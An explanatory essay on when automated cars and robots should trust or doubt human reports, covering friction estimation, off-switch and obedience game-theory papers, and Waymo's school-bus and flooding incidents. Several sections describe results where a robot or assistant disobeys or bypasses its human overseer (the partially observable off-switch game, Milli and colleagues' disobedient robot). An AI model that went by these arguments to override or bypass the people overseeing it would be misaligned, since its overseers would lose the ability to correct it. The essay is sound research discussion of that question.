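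Ambiguous wording is a problem even when the driver is right about the road. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open models that handle both images and text, using yes-or-no questions about driving scenes. On questions about bad weather, the models mostly gave consistent answers when a question was rephrased. When it was negated, five of the six were right only 37 to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, reached 73%.

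A language model with this weakness could interpret "the road isn't dry any more" as a report that the road is dry. The lane-keeping controller would then start with the same wrong prior as after a false report, and the friction readings would correct it in the same way. The controller's protection against mistaken drivers therefore also applies when the driver is right but the language model misinterprets the report.

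The language model in Wang and colleagues' experiment received only text, and results from Gangisetty and colleagues give reason to doubt that small models would make good use of a camera to check the driver's words. They altered photographs taken in clear weather to show fog, rain or snow, and repeated their questions. The models changed their answers in 13 to 39% of cases overall, and in 26% on average when the new weather was snow. Not all the unchanged answers were errors, because some answers should stay the same in any weather. But the models also gave confident driving advice with no picture at all, which suggests that they often answered from the wording of the question.

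Small differences in phrasing can change a car's path when the words feed directly into the planner. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, gave a planning model differently worded passenger instructions for the same recorded scenes. After removing about twenty scenes with extreme errors, they found that the best wording for each scene brought the planned path 5% closer to the car's actual path than giving no instruction, while the worst wording took it 8% further away. Every instruction was reasonable, so the study doesn't cover passengers who are wrong about the road or ask for something dangerous. Greer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a real vehicle would need a clear rule for when words may influence its driving.

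Other systems hardly respond to the passenger's words, which can look like good judgment. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran driving models twice in the same scene with conflicting instructions, such as to turn left and to go straight on, both of which were safe and feasible. In the main simulated tests, for 93.2% of the successful runs, the model failed when given the other instruction. Typically, it carried out the manoeuvre it was biased towards and failed when the passenger asked for the alternative. *doPlan* (2026) found something similar in Alpamayo 2.0, a driving model that plans a path from camera images. With the model's default settings, adding a passenger's instruction to turn left or right increased movement towards the requested side by only 1.3 percentage points, to 49.3%.

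A car like this might drive safely after a false "it is dry" simply because the driver's reports have no effect on it, in which case it would also ignore a correct warning about ice. A test with mistaken drivers should therefore pair a true report with a false one on the same icy road, as You et al. do. A car that weighs reports well would slow down for the true report and soon recover from the false one.

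*Cartender* (2026) tries to make a driving model more selective by scoring how well each instruction fits the scene. With the score, the model carried out 14% of the instructions that were infeasible in the scene, down from 53% without it. In a separate measurement, however, the share of feasible requests it fulfilled also fell, from 62% to 44%. At the standard threshold, the score missed about a quarter of the infeasible instructions, and about a quarter of the instructions it flagged were feasible.

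A similar filter for surface reports would reject some correct warnings along with mistaken assurances. Rejecting a correct warning is the worse error, so a designer could apply the filter only to reports that would make the car drive faster.

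## Robots that decide when to doubt a person

Wang and colleagues' controller recovers from a false report by taking readings until they outweigh what the driver told it. It never determines that the report was false. For about ten years, roboticists have worked on the step it leaves out, deciding when to go against what a person says. Most of their robots are designed to learn what a person wants, so the methods need some changes to work when a person is wrong about a road.

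### Whether to obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who supervises a robot. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what makes an action rewarding.

The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, which for a car might be travel time, comfort and distance from other vehicles. The weights, θ, describe the person's preferences. A perfectly rational person would always order the best action. The person in the model is noisily rational, and orders action a with a probability proportional to

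exp(Q(a) / T)

Q(a) is the value of the action to the person, and T is the noise level. When T is close to 0, the person always orders the best action, and when T is very large, the person's orders are random. If T is 2, as in most of the simulations, and two actions differ in value by 2.8, the person orders the better one 80% of the time.

In this model, obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the order. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and can never do better than the person's orders. The alternative is a robot that uses each order as evidence to estimate θ and takes the action that looks best under that estimate.

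Suppose a passenger chooses between the same two routes on three trips and orders the one he really prefers 80% of the time. An obedient car takes the right route on 80% of trips. On the third trip, a car that follows the majority of his three orders is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), because it disobeys him when the third order contradicts the other two.

Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this. A robot that acts on its posterior mean for θ can expect at least as much reward in every round as an obedient one, and it obeys blindly only if the person is perfectly rational. The noisier the person's orders, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, but the more slowly it learns.

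The proof assumes the robot's model of the person is right. If the model leaves out features the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A car with no feature for travel sickness would treat a passenger's orders to slow down in bends as noise. If no set of weights could make an order the best choice, the robot never carries it out. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm, because they make the robot more obedient than it needs to be, but it still gains the full advantage in the end.

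The robot may also misjudge how rational the person is. The effect depends on how it estimates θ. A Bayesian robot weighs the orders against a prior, so it gives them too little weight if it assumes too much noise. A maximum-likelihood robot has no prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. A wrong noise level multiplies all the weights in its estimate by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. This doesn't hold for friction, where the assumed noise determines how much weight a report gets relative to a sensor reading.

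Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and for each one calculates what it would have done if it had inferred θ from that order alone. With the right features, a maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always have chosen the ordered action. If it would often have chosen a different one, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

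They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. One of their examples is a self-driving car that is going too fast in the snow and should let its owner take over. That owner wants to slow down, so obeying her does little harm even if she is wrong. A driver who wants to speed up because he thinks an icy road is dry deserves the benefit of the doubt much less.

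### When the person is wrong about a fact

People in Milli and colleagues' model make random slips, but they do not misperceive the world. A driver who mistakes ice for asphalt makes the same mistake every time he looks. A robot using this model would see him repeatedly order it to drive fast on ice and infer that he cares more about speed than about staying on the road. The researchers acknowledge that people are not actually noisily rational, and cite work that models people with false beliefs.

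In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, a robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. If the person is rational and knows what she wants, but the robot is unsure what that is, the robot loses nothing by waiting, because she will stop the action only when it would be harmful.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side information that the other lacks. In their example, an assistant program has code that will delete some files for a person. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. They cannot tell each other. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

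| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So even an assistant that shares the interests of a perfectly rational person does best to bypass her half the time.

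Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, extra information has unpredictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

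In a car, the tyres and the driver each provide information that the other does not. According to Garber and colleagues, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide alone. A driver who says "It is dry" passes on much less than that, because he gives his conclusion but not what he saw. "The road is black and there is frost on the verge" would be more useful to the car, even if he had concluded that the road was merely wet.

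The game still does not include a mistaken driver. A rational driver would allow for the fact that some icy roads look exactly like dry ones, but a driver who mistakes black ice for asphalt does not. Garber and colleagues come closest to modeling this driver in a variant where the person ignores what she could learn from the assistant's decision to wait, like a driver who doesn't wonder why his car has slowed down. In that variant, giving the person more information can lower the payoff.

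In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) responds to these results by ranking deference above everything else. His assistant scores its options on five values, in descending order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and usefulness. The weights are so far apart that no gain in usefulness can make up for a failure to defer. The assistant therefore always waits, even when it knows more than the person and however irrational the person is.

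Nayebi proves, however, that an assistant can accept correction in the required way and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the person stops the assistant whenever her evidence, including the assistant's messages, favours stopping it. He also assumes that switching off is harmless on average. Neither assumption suits an icy road, because a driver who dismisses the car's low-grip reading will not stop it from going too fast, and switching the car off at 80 km/h is not harmless.

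Others question how widely the original argument for deference applies. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief about the person's wishes and any pattern of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain what the person wants and knows she is irrational.

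*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the argument for deference weakens if the robot can get the same information from another source. For a car, this is the most important condition. The car can learn where a passenger wants to go and how much he minds being late only from him, but it can also get information about the road through its tyres. The case for deference is therefore strong for the passenger's wishes and weak for his reports of surface conditions.

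### Noticing that no explanation fits

A robot also needs to detect when it has misunderstood someone. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while people guide it by hand or push it to correct its path. The arm's software has a short list of things a person might care about, such as taking an efficient path, keeping the cup near the table, or keeping it away from a laptop.

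Ordinary learning methods treat every push as evidence about which item on the list matters. If the person pushes for a reason that is not on the list, such as keeping coffee off his clothes, the robot attributes the push to an item that is on the list and learns a preference he does not have.

Bobu and colleagues add a second unknown, β, which they call situational confidence. If C(u) is the cost of an input u under some candidate objective, the probability of that input is proportional to

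exp(−β · C(u))

When β is high, the person nearly always chooses the input that best serves their objective, and when β is 0 all inputs are equally likely. (Milli and colleagues use β for the noise level written T above, so a higher value of their β means noisier choices.) The robot estimates the objective and β together. If one objective makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the robot infers that objective and a high β. If none does, only low values of β remain plausible. At β = 0 every objective predicts the input equally well, so the input doesn't change the robot's belief about the objective.

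That calculation is too slow for corrections made while the arm is moving, so the researchers use a shortcut. For each push u, the software finds the weakest push u* that would have changed the listed features in the same way, and computes

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is how heavily the person weighs effort. Suppose λ = 1 and the weakest push has a squared size of 4. If the actual push has a squared size of 5, β is 3.5, and if it has a squared size of 20, β is 0.22. Someone who pushes mostly sideways uses a lot of effort to change the cup's height a little, so they are probably not trying to correct the height. The software uses pushes recorded for known purposes to convert β into the probability that something on the list explains the push, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

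Bobu and colleagues ran three experiments with 12 people in each. In the first, people guided the arm by hand. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, which was on the list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which were not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every objective.

The method failed when an unlisted aim looked like a listed one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they were protecting the laptop. The method also had trouble with single demonstrations of keeping the cup near the table, because most people lowered the arm gradually, while the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once. From all 12 demonstrations together, the robot inferred the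 right objective.

The second experiment recorded single pushes. β was significantly higher when the person's aim was on the list (p = 0.0017).

In the third, people corrected the arm as it learned with the new method and with one that kept β fixed. The two methods came equally close to the desired behaviour when the person's aim was on the list. When it was not, the new method came significantly closer (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unwanted learning. They did not find the robot any better at completing the task or understanding them, which makes sense because its list still did not include what they wanted. The participants were aged 18 to 30, most had a technical background, and the researchers told them what to teach, so corrections from people pursuing their own aims at home might be harder to interpret.

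Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a rich enough list of possible explanations will find one that fits almost any single input, so it needs many varied inputs to detect that the list is incomplete. Low confidence also isn't enough to determine whether the list is incomplete or the person behaves differently from the model.

When the model fits badly, Milli and colleagues' robot keeps obeying, while this one learns less. A robot can do both, because it can follow an instruction without drawing any conclusion from it. For example, a car could give a driver the sharper accelerator response he asks for without changing its friction estimate or the speed limit it derives from that estimate for the next bend.

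### A contradiction test for friction

Checking a surface report against a friction estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the car enters "it is dry" as 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the tyres indicate 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The squared normalised gap is

(0.9 − 0.35)² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.3025 / 0.0125 = 24.2

If both numbers were for the same road and both margins were right, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and would reach 24.2 about once in a million times.

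The test checks whether any value of μ can explain both the report and the measurement, much as Bobu and colleagues check whether any objective can explain a push. The best candidate is the precision-weighted average, 0.46. It lies 4.4 standard deviations from the report and 2.2 from the measurement, and the squares of those distances add up to 24.2. Without the test, the car would use 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.045 and calculate that it could stop from 80 km/h in 55 m, but at μ = 0.35 it would need 72 m.

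A limit of 3.84 would be too low for a test that runs all the time, because at five independent readings a second it would produce a false alarm every four seconds on average. A limit of 23.9 would produce one false alarm per million readings on average, or about one in 55 hours of driving. The example would still just exceed this limit.

The standard deviation assigned to the driver's report also affects the test. Dry cobblestones with μ = 0.6 are well within the range that Müller and Müller measured, yet a reading of 0.6 gives a gap of 7.2, so the test flags a conflict even when the driver has correctly said "dry". Increasing the standard deviation to 0.2 reduces that gap to 2.1, while the icy reading still gives 7.1. At 0.3, the icy reading gives only 3.3 and passes the 5% test. Missing this conflict is less dangerous than it sounds, because one precise reading then corrects most of the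 error.

Overconfident friction estimates are a bigger problem. Two of the standard filters in Ojala's comparison gave error margins that were far too narrow. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero, their real spread was at least nine times what the filters gave. A margin given as 0.05 would then really be about 0.45, and the gap of 24.2 would shrink to 1.4, which is no contradiction. A designer should therefore check the estimator's margins on real roads before letting the car use them against a driver.

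### Finding out who is wrong

A large gap between the driver's report and the vehicle's estimate shows that the two conflict, but not why. The driver may have mistaken ice for asphalt, or the grip sensor may have failed. Both may be right if the tyres crossed a patch of ice on an otherwise dry road. The software may also have transcribed "it isn't dry" incorrectly.

Which explanation is most likely depends on the weather. In the earlier example, the chance of ice started at 20% and rose to 78% after the classifier that Hariharan and colleagues built reported "slip" and the driver said "dry". On a mild afternoon, with a starting chance of 2%, the same two reports leave only a 23% chance of ice, and a false alarm from the classifier is more likely. The car should slow down in both cases, since even 23% is far above the 1% threshold, but on the mild afternoon it has little reason to conclude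 that the driver was wrong.

Some shared-control systems give the driver more control when the automation seems unreliable. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, observe that most designs assume the automation is more reliable than the driver. Their system predicts where faulty steering or acceleration commands would take the car in the next half second. As the risk of leaving the safe area or hitting another vehicle rises, it shifts authority from the automation to the driver.

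*Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) uses a simpler rule for a robot that inserts a peg into a hole. The robot's share of control is 1 minus its probability of failure. With a person sharing control, the robot could complete the task despite position errors more than five times as large as it could handle alone. The researchers had to smooth changes in the robot's share because control otherwise switched rapidly back and forth when the person and the robot disagreed.

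Their extension to several independent failures multiplies the failure probabilities, which would be a mistake in a car. If two faults each had a 50% chance of occurring, the machine would keep 75% of the control, although the chance that neither occurs is only 25%.

Neither system compares the machine's failings with the person's. That may be reasonable for inserting a peg into a hole that the operator can see on camera, but a broken grip sensor does not make a driver better at recognising black ice. If there is reason to doubt both the sensor and the driver, the car should slow down and gather more evidence.

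The most direct evidence comes from a short brake test on a straight road. If μ is 0.35, the tyres can provide at most 3.4 m/s² of deceleration. If the car reaches 4 m/s², μ is at least 0.41, so the measurement of 0.35 was too low, at least for this stretch. Half a second of braking at that rate slows the car by about 7 km/h. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² could not distinguish a μ of 0.35 from one of 0.9, because both allow it.

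Before it brakes, the car has to check that nobody is close behind. It should also measure the deceleration with an accelerometer, since a faulty wheel-speed sensor might have caused the contradiction. An electric car with separate front and rear motors could in principle drive one axle and brake the other, which would load the tyres without changing the car's speed much.

A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. A camera often misses the same ice as the driver, but a thermometer is cheap and much more independent. If the road surface is at 12 °C, a low friction reading must come from a fault or from something other than ice, such as mud or oil.

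The car can also ask the driver. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person on a shared task could stop and ask when its confidence is low. "Do you mean here or after the bend?" may reveal that the driver and the car are both right, and "What does the road look like?" gives the car an observation to add to its own. "Are you sure it is dry?" is a poor question because most drivers would repeat themselves. At 80 km/h, the car travels 111 m during a five-second exchange, so it should slow down before asking.

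Firm braking and a question can together separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | Firm braking | The driver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The driver mistook ice for a dry road | Wheels slip early | Describes a dry-looking road here |
| The grip sensor failed | Car brakes normally | Describes a dry-looking road here |
| The tyres crossed a patch of ice | Car brakes normally | Mentions the patch, or meant the road ahead |
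| The software misheard | Wheels slip early | Corrects the software |

The results will not always be this clear, because a driver who missed the patch of ice will give the same answer as one whose car has a broken sensor. The car may need to compare several later readings to tell which case it is in.

### Keeping score

Once a check has shown whether the driver or the car was right, the car can add the result to a reliability score for that driver, as *C-TRAIL* does for a language model. A simple score starts from the average driver's error rate. If drivers call 30% of icy roads dry, the software can treat a new driver as though they had already reported on ten icy roads and called three of them dry, then add their own results.

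A driver who then calls five icy roads dry has an error rate of 8 in 15, or 53%, on icy roads. His next "dry" lowers the chance of ice from 20% to 12%, compared with 7.3% for an average driver. Someone who correctly recognises 20 icy roads in a row has an error rate of 3 in 30, or 10%, and her "dry" lowers the chance to 2.6%. The car should stay slow in both cases. A driver would have to recognise 69 icy roads in a row before a "dry" report brought the chance below 1%. At 20 icy roads a winter, that would take until the fourth winter.

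The score makes more difference where ice is possible but unlikely. A driver's report of "dry" justifies normal speed only if the starting chance of ice is below a certain limit. That limit rises from about 3% to nearly 9% for the driver with 20 correct calls and falls to 1.8% for the one with five mistakes.

A bad record can also make the car ignore a driver when he is right. Suppose the driver with five mistakes says "ice" on a road where the starting chance is 0.5%. His record shows that he often misses ice, but not that he imagines it. If he still says "ice" on only 5% of dry roads, his warning raises the chance to 4.5%, and the car should slow down. A car that kept a single score for all his reports might ignore the warning, leave the chance at 0.5% and drive onto ice at normal speed. The software should therefore keep separate scores for "dry" and "ice" reports.

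A faulty sensor can also distort the score. If it reads too low on dry roads and the car treats its readings as true, every correct report of "dry" counts as a mistake. The driver's reports then lose weight just when they are the best evidence of the fault. To prevent this, the car should count a case toward the score only after an independent check. The check that Milli and colleagues propose for missing features suggests another safeguard. If several drivers contradict the sensor on different warm days, the sensor is more likely to be wrong than the drivers.

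Correct warnings are also harder to confirm than false assurances. A false report of a dry road may be exposed when the car slides, but after a correct report of ice the car slows down and its tyres never come near their limit, so the report doesn't count in the driver's favour unless the car makes a brake test. The software should also give old results less weight, since a driver who misjudged ice in November may have learned something by February. It also has to identify the driver, which in a family car means recognising the person and not just the key.

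## A robotaxi that accepted a wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. It sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The road was dry, and grip played no part in the incident. It is relevant to surface reports because a false "it is dry" could cause harm in the same way. The vehicle first responded correctly by stopping, but it sent a factual question to a person and acted on the wrong answer. The incident also happened on a public street while pupils were boarding, whereas the false reports to the lane-keeping controller were all simulated.

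### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot order changes, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, in March 2026. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no divider, and a 35 mph limit. The bus, heading west, had stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The Waymo car, heading east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop.

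Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it, driving between the bus and the Waymo car. They may have briefly hidden the bus's lights or stop arms from the Waymo car's cameras, though investigators have not reported that they did.

After stopping, the Waymo car sent its question. Before the answer came, another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car moved off, and a car behind it also passed the bus. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and there was no crash.

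NTSB has not published what the car's cameras detected. The stop and the wording of the question suggest that the software rated an active school bus as likely but not certain. It is also unknown whether the passing cars affected the software or the agent. Most drivers know the rule, so a car driving past a bus is evidence that the bus isn't loading. Four cars may add little to that evidence, because a driver who sees others go past is more likely to follow. The four may amount to little more than one mistake repeated, much like a driver saying "dry" four times.

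The question was also poorly designed because it combined two facts. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as an option, would have distinguished these cases.

### How much the "No" counted

The most important unknown is how the software weighed the answer. It may have treated the agent's reply as final. It may have combined the reply with its own estimate, and the result was low enough for the car to go. Or its cameras may have lost sight of the signals by then, so nothing contradicted the "No". Each of these problems would need a different fix.

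Suppose cars ask agents whether each of 1,000 buses has active signals, 900 of them do, and agents are wrong 2% of the time. The agents will answer "No" 116 times, and 18 of those answers, about 16%, will be wrong. That is above the 1% limit from the icy-road example, so the cars should stay where they are. A single "No" would justify moving only if agents mistook active signals for inactive ones at most about once in 900 times.

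If only 100 of the 1,000 buses have active signals, two of the 884 "No" answers are wrong, and accepting a "No" is reasonable. The software's decision in Austin may therefore have been defensible even though it turned out badly, depending on the probability it assigned to active signals before it asked. Agents are probably also less accurate on these questions than on buses in general, because the software refers only the cases it has difficulty classifying.

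School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates what investigators have found. They have established that the agent gave a wrong answer and that the car then moved. They have not yet determined the probable cause, which could include the question the agent was asked, the picture the agent saw, or a rule that let a one-word answer cancel a stop.

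CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gives 12 to 14 months from January 2026 for a final report, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24 months.

### Advice that the car may reject

By Waymo's own account, its cars can reject advice from remote agents. Waymo (2024) explained that an agent can go as far as proposing a path, but the driving software evaluates the input, stays in control, and may stop anyway if that is safest. Waymo titled its later account *Advice, not control* (2026). Ryan McNamara, the company's head of global operations, wrote that agents answer the software's requests with advice it can "use or reject", as quoted by Futurism.

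McNamara said about 70 agents were on duty worldwide, including a US team that deals with collisions and the police. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars two months earlier, so there was roughly one agent for every 44 cars, although not every car is on the road at once.

The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the practice and compares it to air traffic control. Agents view camera feeds and sensor data, and if their guidance doesn't match what the car has detected, the car can request guidance again or reject it and stay in its safe state. According to the newsletter, Zoox works in a similar way, while at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide, people can drive the cars remotely.

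Allowing a car to refuse human advice protects people only if its software can recognise bad advice. In Austin, the safe choice was to stay stopped, but the car moved. Either the software found no conflict between the wrong answer, "No", and its own evidence, or it found one and went ahead anyway.

An agent who works from the car's cameras is also not an independent source, since glare that hides the flashing lights from the software may hide them from the agent too. The agent does understand the scene better than the software, which helps when the picture is clear but the situation is unusual. NTSB has not described what was on this agent's screen, or for how long.

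Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects to the distinction between advice and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, whoever is formally in charge, and he mentions an earlier Waymo mishap that involved that question. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he calls the safety case for this arrangement "fundamentally broken" because companies treat the agents as having no safety role.

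He is right about the effect. Although the agent's "no" is a report rather than a command, it has the same effect as "go" if the software drives off whenever it receives that answer.

In an investigation report, Senator Markey's office takes a similar view of the agents' importance. It says they give guidance, approvals and clarifications but don't usually control the steering, brakes or accelerator, and it argues that a car with no safety driver needs far stricter safeguards around them. Senator Markey has also criticised the use of overseas agents, citing liability and cybersecurity, though the agent who gave the wrong answer about the bus was in Michigan.

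### Another way to undo a correct stop

Waymo cars had been passing Austin school buses for months before this, apparently without human assistance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

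Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo filed the recall in December and counted 12 citations related to the fault.

That repair removed one way the software could abandon a stop. The filing does not mention remote agents, and in January an agent's answer created another way. A rule attached to the stop itself ("do not move while the lights flash or the arm is out") would have covered both, as long as the sensors could still detect the signals.

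The violations continued after the update. There were three in December before the one on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). By then the school district had counted 24 since August, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. It had also demanded that Waymo stop operating while pupils were travelling. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from a federal regulator, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply, but the company declined to.

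Waymo and Koopman disagree about how this compares with human drivers. The district issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles over the same months, so Waymo's share was about 0.3%. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News he was confident that the cars did better than people around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse. Settling the disagreement would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

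On 9 November 2026 the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents came after the November 2025 fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Topka had cited 19 Austin incidents by late November, and the district's total was only 24 in mid-January, so many must have happened later or elsewhere, unless NHTSA counts differently.

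Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That period included the summer holiday, but all of Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the lack of citations is some evidence that violations fell. None of this shows how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer.

### Cars in floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the water carried the car into Salado Creek.

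Waymo's filing contains no sign that a person had judged the water passable. The car's sensors detected the hazard, but its own software responded too weakly. Slowing down makes sense on ice, but it helps far less in deep water, where a car can float or stall at any speed.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it kept them from driving in places and weather where they might encounter a flooded high-speed road. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that the software may have been an overcorrection, since earlier versions sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles.

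Despite the restrictions, Waymos drove into floodwater again on 20 May in Atlanta, where a weather station recorded 4.27 inches of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Waymo said the flooding began before the official flash-flood warning.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the AJC, told the newspaper that her car got stuck three times during one of the Atlanta rides and that a customer service agent twice reversed it out of the water (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Her account is hard to reconcile with McNamara's earlier statement that the service does not rely on remote drivers, unless the agent proposed a path and the software did the reversing. Either way, the agent stepped in after it got stuck, and nobody had told the car that the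 road was clear.

Knudsen also noticed that, under a bridge, traffic in the left lane was getting through fairly easily, while the right lane was deeper. The car took the right lane and got stuck. AJC doesn't report that she tried to tell the car or had any way to. Her observation would have been a useful surface report, and the car could have checked it by watching the traffic in the left lane.

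### What it costs to keep a stop

Waymo could adopt a one-way rule, similar in spirit to one aviation uses for runway reports. An agent's "Yes" could make a car stop or stay stopped, but a single "No" could not cancel a stop based on the car's own detection. Under this rule, the car in Austin would have waited until it detected that the school bus's lights were off and its arms were folded. A school bus usually moves on within a minute or two, so the delay would have been minor.

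It would do more harm when the detection was false. A car that mistook a parked bus for a loading one could block a lane until someone came to fetch it. In the San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. The stop may well have been prudent, but it blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the jam worse, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

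A second agent would allow cars that had stopped by mistake to move again. The software could send the question to another person only after a first "No", and the car would move only if both agreed. In the example with 900 active buses, this adds 116 questions to the original 1,000. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, the number of cars wrongly released would fall from 18 to fewer than one. But both agents would see the same video, and if half of the mistakes come from pictures in which nobody could make out the signals, about nine cars would still drive past an active bus.

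The other problem is that requests to agents can queue up. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked an agent to confirm, according to a company post quoted by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. So many cars asked at once that the agents couldn't keep up. Cars stalled in traffic, and some robotaxis blocked others.

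If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 questions a minute. If 500 cars sent questions at once, the last would wait about three and a half minutes, or seven if every question needed two agents. Waymo could require a second agent only for the few questions where a wrong "No" puts someone in danger, and use one agent or none for questions about dark traffic lights.

Showing the agent the car's evidence would be easier. Along with the question, the screen could display the frames in which the software detected red lights or a stop arm, preferably as a short clip, since a flashing light is dark part of the time. But agents might start to approve whatever the software had concluded, and their answers would then add nothing. One way to avoid this is to ask first without showing the car's conclusion, and to show the evidence only if the answer contradicts it, with a message such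 as "The car detected an extended stop arm four seconds ago. Please look again." If the agent still answered "No" after seeing the arm, and explained why, that answer would deserve more weight than one given after only a glance at the scene.

These remedies work less well for ice. A stop arm is easy to see in good video, but a second agent would probably miss black ice that the first had missed. A freezing night could also cause hundreds of cars to send questions at once, as happened in the power cut.

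Unlike the car in Austin, a car on a level icy road can usually keep moving slowly, so it doesn't need an agent's permission to get out of the way. At 20 km/h it can brake to a stop in 16 m even if μ is 0.1. An agent's answer of "No, it isn't icy" could only let it go faster, and the car can wait to speed up until it has braked hard enough to measure the grip itself.

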